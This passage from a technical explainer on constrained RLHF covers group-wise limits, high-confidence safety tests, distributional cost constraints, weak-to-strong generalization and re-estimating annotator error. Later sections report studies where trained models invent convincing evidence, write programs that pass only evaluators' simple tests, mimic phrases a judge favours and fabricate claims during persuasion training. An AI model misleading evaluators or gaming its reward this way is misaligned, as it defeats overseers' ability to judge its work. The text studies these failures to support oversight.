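| One limit for all prompts | 8% | 27% | 24% | 89% |
| A limit for each group | 10% | 28% | 10% | 88% |

The single limit has one multiplier, 1.9, which divides the odds of a flagged answer by 6.4 on every prompt. The prompts with the highest flag rates before the constraint therefore still have the highest rates after it. Separate limits raise the multiplier for the hard prompts to 2.9, which lowers their flag rate to 10%.

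Yet the share of bad answers to hard prompts hardly changes, because 86% of the model's unflagged answers to those prompts are also bad. Group constraints can correct an uneven flag rate, but they don't remove the errors the annotator misses, which matter most where the model is weakest.

Separate constraints for each group also require the developer to know which group each prompt belongs to, and each group may need a different bound if the annotator wrongly flags good answers more often in some groups than in others. A sample of 1,000 answers estimates an overall rate of 10% with a standard error of about 1 percentage point. A group with 2% of the prompts contributes only 20 of those answers, so the standard error for the same rate in that group is 6.7 points.

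Similar problems arise in ordinary classification. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) reviews the usual remedies, which include giving minority groups more weight and training for the worst case instead of the average. When nobody has recorded the groups, other methods try to identify the disadvantaged cases from the model's behaviour. In preference training, Latham and Moharrami's constraint similarly sets a minimum reward for a protected group.

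### A safety test with a confidence level

Even the overall average comes from a sample, so a model may pass by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a final test to Safe RLHF. Their method, HC-RLHF, has four steps:

1. Set aside some of the prompts for the test.
2. Train on the rest with a stricter constraint than necessary, which adds a multiple of the cost's standard deviation to its average.
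3. Generate answers to the $m$ held-out prompts and compute an upper confidence limit on the average cost, $\bar c+t_{1-\delta}\,\hat s/\sqrt m$, where $\hat s$ is the standard deviation of the costs and $t_{1-\delta}$ comes from Student's t-distribution.
4. Return the model only if this limit is within the threshold. Otherwise report that no solution was found, so that the developer can keep the old model.

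The probability of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the threshold is then at most $\delta$. With a 10% limit on flags, $\delta=0.1$ and 1,000 held-out answers, a model with 88 flags would pass and one with 90 would fail. This calculation assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution, which is reasonable for large samples. Hoeffding's inequality avoids that assumption but requires bounded costs and would allow only 66 flags.

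In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, every candidate passed the test, and none exceeded the threshold on a much larger set of prompts. Thirty trials without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5%, just under the promised 10%. In a comparison at five thresholds, with one run each, HC-RLHF met all five and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

HC-RLHF didn't seem to sacrifice helpfulness. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's answers more helpful than Safe RLHF's in 55 cases and less helpful in 30. For harmlessness, the counts were 46 and 29.

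The guarantee covers the average cost assigned by the learned cost model, but does not establish whether the cost model is right. Chittepu and colleagues trained the cost model only on comparisons, which leave its zero point undefined, so the test can show with 90% confidence that a language model meets the threshold, but not how strict that threshold is. The guarantee also assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts, which may stop being true if people learn to phrase harmful requests differently.

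A confidence level doesn't address concentrated harm either, unless the developer tests each group. If the developer splits a 10% chance of error equally among ten groups, each test has to hold with 99% confidence. A group with 100 held-out answers would then meet a 10% limit only if at most three were flagged, by an exact binomial calculation.

### Constraining the whole distribution of costs

If an annotator scores the harm in each answer instead of giving a yes-or-no flag, two models with the same average can have very different worst cases. One might have a harm score of 1 on every answer, and the other a score of 100 on one answer in a hundred and 0 on the rest. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the limit on the average with a constraint on the whole distribution of scores, using a method called Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD).

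The ideal is first-order stochastic dominance, which means that for every cost level, the new policy is no more likely to exceed it than the reference model. Let $Q(q)$ be the cost at quantile $q$, so that $Q(0.9)$ is the level that 90% of answers stay at or below. Dominance requires the new policy's quantiles to be no higher than the reference model's at every $q$. Since that is hard to enforce directly, RAD uses

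$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(0,\;Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_\pi(q)\big)\,dq\ \ge\ \kappa,$$

where $w$ is a weight for each quantile and $\kappa$ is the required improvement. Weighting only the top 10% of quantiles, for example, targets the average cost of the worst tenth of answers, known as the conditional value at risk (CVaR).

The formula counts improvements and ignores deteriorations. Suppose every answer from the reference model has a cost of 0, while the new policy's answers have a cost of −12 in 90% of cases and 100 in the other 10%. With equal weights, the integral is 10.8, which satisfies the constraint at $\kappa=10$, the value used in the experiments. But the average cost has fallen by only 0.8, and one answer in ten is far worse than before. The paper's guarantee of an improvement of at least $\kappa$ therefore holds only if no quantile gets worse. Chittepu and colleagues report that such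 deteriorations typically shrink towards zero during training, although the constraint doesn't enforce this. The policy in this example would fail the constraint if all the weight were on the worst tenth.

They trained a 3-billion-parameter model three times with each set of weights. They used the cost model from training to classify answers to ordinary test prompts as safe or unsafe, and GPT-4o-mini to compare answers to HarmBench's adversarial prompts, which they had not used in training.

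| Method | Safe answers | HarmBench: wins against Safe RLHF | HarmBench: losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 55% | 12% | 68% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38% | 40% |
| RAD, one high quantile | 88% | 40% | 32% |
| RAD, exponentially rising weights | 96% | 28% | 20% |
| RAD, worst answers only (CVaR) | 97% | 29% | 25% |

With equal weights, RAD did no better than a limit on the average. The gains came from giving the worst answers more weight. The CVaR version's worst answers had lower costs than Safe RLHF's, but its average cost was higher and the reward model rated its answers less helpful. Results for the version that targeted one quantile varied widely between runs.

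RAD adds nothing when a detector can only flag an answer or not, because the average of a 0-or-1 output determines its whole distribution. A developer could instead sample many answers to each prompt, estimate that prompt's flag rate, and constrain the distribution of those rates. That would reveal a small set of failing prompts without anyone having to specify them in advance.

### Which errors a stronger model inherits

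The exact projection adjusts each answer's probability separately, but a trained model generalises from one case to another. The model may therefore learn what an unreliable annotator was trying to judge and ignore many of the annotator's mistakes. Researchers test this by training a strong model, the student, on labels from a weaker one, the supervisor. If the student is more accurate than its supervisor, they call the result weak-to-strong generalization.

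The best-known result dates from 2023. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from GPT-2, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-2 on a variety of tasks, though not as well as when it learned from true labels. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain how this is possible. For squared error, they prove that

$$\text{student's error}\ \le\ \text{supervisor's error}-\text{disagreement between the two}.$$

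If the supervisor's error is 5 and the student's predictions differ from the supervisor's by 2, the student's error is at most 3. The proof assumes that the student can represent the truth and picks the best fit to the supervisor's labels from a convex set, such as all linear functions of some fixed features. The student's prediction is then the point in that set closest to the supervisor's, and the inequality follows from a version of Pythagoras' theorem. The student is more accurate than the supervisor because it fails to copy some of the supervisor's errors, so a student flexible enough to copy all the labels would be no more accurate.

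An error bound of 20% does not distinguish between two annotators that each mislabel 20% of messages, one at random and the other on every sarcastic message and nowhere else. A student that learns from the first annotator and can't predict its errors will give the right label a probability of about 80% each time, so its most probable label will always be right. A student that learns from the second and can recognise sarcasm will learn to mislabel sarcastic messages and stay at 80% accuracy.

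Theoretical work in 2026 makes this contrast precise in simple models. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) analyses linear regression with many variables and finds that the supervisor's errors pass one-to-one into whatever the student learns. Noise in the directions that the student doesn't learn has little effect, while anything missing from the supervisor's representation limits how good the student can become. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) find that, in a favourable case, the student's error can scale as the square of its supervisor's, so that dividing the supervisor's error by 10 divides the student's by 100. Other targets and stopping times give a smaller improvement or none.

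So the most accurate supervisor isn't always the best one to learn from. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study students that learn by a fixed linear rule, such as a linear classifier on top of a frozen model. In one example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in each of two worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. This could happen if the supervisor's error had one component of size 4 and another of size 1, and the student had an unavoidable error of 2. The student's total error would be $2+1=3$ if it filtered out the larger component, but $2+4=6$, worse than its supervisor's, if it filtered out only the smaller one.

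A developer can't determine from unlabelled data which case applies. Li and Cai construct two worlds in which the inputs, the supervisors' labels and the trained students are identical and only the unseen truth differs, so a developer can't tell the worlds apart by analysing agreement between supervisors. Training on the first supervisor's labels raises the error from 3.25 to 4.25 in one world and lowers it from 11.25 to 8.25 in the other.

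A moderate number of correct labels can show whether training would help. In Li and Cai's simulations, about 100 were enough for 90% confidence when all the open questions were essentially the same. For independent questions, the number needed rose from 175 for two questions to 749 for 256. In another simulation, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors pointed equally in all directions and 0.34 when they had more structure. All the experiments used synthetic data, and Li and Cai leave open how often the problem occurs in practice.

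Students can do worse than their supervisors on real data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which supervisors trained on ordinary photographs labelled distorted ones. The student was less accurate than its supervisor on 11 of the 19 kinds of distortion tested. The paper's remedy uses several supervisors. The student first trains only on cases where all of them agree, then learns how much weight to give each. It usually gave the most weight to the best supervisor, and the method beat the best alternative by 33% to 57%, depending on the task. But an error that all the supervisors share would enter training in the first phase, because they would agree on it.

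Imbalanced data can cause similar failures. A supervisor that has mostly seen cows in pastures and camels in deserts may judge the animal partly by its background. Liu and colleagues analyse what happens when such a supervisor labels new examples for a stronger student. The student outperforms the supervisor, given enough labels, if unusual backgrounds are equally common in the supervisor's training data and in the new examples. If the proportions differ, the gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference, and the student can fail to improve on the supervisor even with unlimited labels. On image benchmarks, retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about consistently improved the results and required no background labels.

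More training isn't always better, either. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the less a student disagrees with its supervisor, the closer its error and calibration (how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy) must be to the supervisor's. The paper's experiments tested judgements of harmlessness by models with at most about 1.5 billion parameters. A soft constraint can help by removing the pressure to imitate once the student agrees with the annotator often enough, but the student may already have copied the annotator's errors if they are easy to learn.

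### When training changes the error rate

Preference training changes the policy's answers, and the annotator may find the new ones harder to judge. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. People then had a few minutes per case to judge answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The last column covers only the problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

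| Task | Rise in approval | Evaluators wrong, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model made for the task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training hardly made the answers more correct. On the story questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. On the programming tasks, training rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. Evaluators relied on a few simple tests of their own, and the trained model's wrong programs could pass all of them. Its programs were also harder to read.

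Such a change would invalidate a bound. In the first row, evaluators caught 59% of wrong answers before training and 35% afterwards. Suppose they also rejected 10% of correct answers both times. An overall rejection rate of 22% would then mean that 24% of the answers were wrong before training and 48% after it.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in that paper's training setup. The software cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models didn't see the stories, so they could reward persuasiveness but not correctness. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%. They tested only the general reward model and didn't repeat the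 human study.

Their critique greatly weakens the paper as evidence about ordinary preference training. The evaluators' measured error rates still show what can happen when a policy can learn to sound convincing but has no way to find the correct answer. That situation could also arise without a software fault, on questions too hard for both the policy and the reward model.

More recent work finds similar changes with automated judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a language model's verdicts supplied the reward. During training, the reward rose while the policy's accuracy fell, and the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth steadily declined. Training the policy through debate kept that correlation stable and the policy at its peak accuracy, although the absolute effect on accuracy was small. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion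 Optimization* (2026), the only reward was for changing a listener's belief. With stubborn listeners, the number of invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six within 100 training steps.

### What re-estimating the bound would require

A developer can respond by measuring the annotator's error rates again during training. This requires trusted judgements of the current policy's answers from a source the policy hasn't learned to fool. For the story questions, the trusted answers came from groups of three to five people without a time limit. For programming, the trusted judgements came from an average of 34 tests per problem, compared with the 2.4 that evaluators typically wrote.

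The developer needs more judgements as the policy improves. To estimate a catch rate of 70% with a standard error of 3 percentage points, the developer needs about 230 bad answers. Finding that many means checking about 750 random answers if 31% of the policy's answers are bad, and about 4,700 if 5% are bad. Checking only flagged answers would take fewer judgements, but it can't reveal the errors that the annotator misses.

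The KL divergence between the current policy and the last one checked can help decide when to repeat the check. By Pinsker's inequality, the share of answers that are bad but unflagged can't change by more than $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. A KL divergence of 0.01 nats allows a change of at most about 7 percentage points. This limit is very cautious. In the running example, the projection moves the policy by 0.23 nats, which allows a change of 34 points, but the actual increase is 7.5 points.

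The developer also has to keep the judgements used for checking separate from those used to improve the annotator. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that improved its own agents using a judge model's scores. The agents learned to imitate phrases that the judge favoured, because this raised their scores more easily than doing the task well. Its developers then revised the judge six times, comparing it with expert labels for 54 software repositories, but this didn't solve the problem. One judge, tuned on ten examples, matched those ten better than it matched human judgement in general. Reusing the same test prompts at every check creates a similar risk, and HC-RLHF's guarantee would no longer hold unless the developer used fresh prompts or allowed for the repeated tests.

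Given new estimates of the annotator's error rates, the developer can reset the bound to the rate at which the annotator now flags good answers. But this corrects only for a change in false flags. If the annotator still flags 10% of good answers but now catches 30% of bad ones instead of 70%, the bound stays at 10%. If half of all answers are bad, 44% of those left after removing every flagged answer would still be bad. The developer would then need a better annotator, because no choice of bound could lower that figure.
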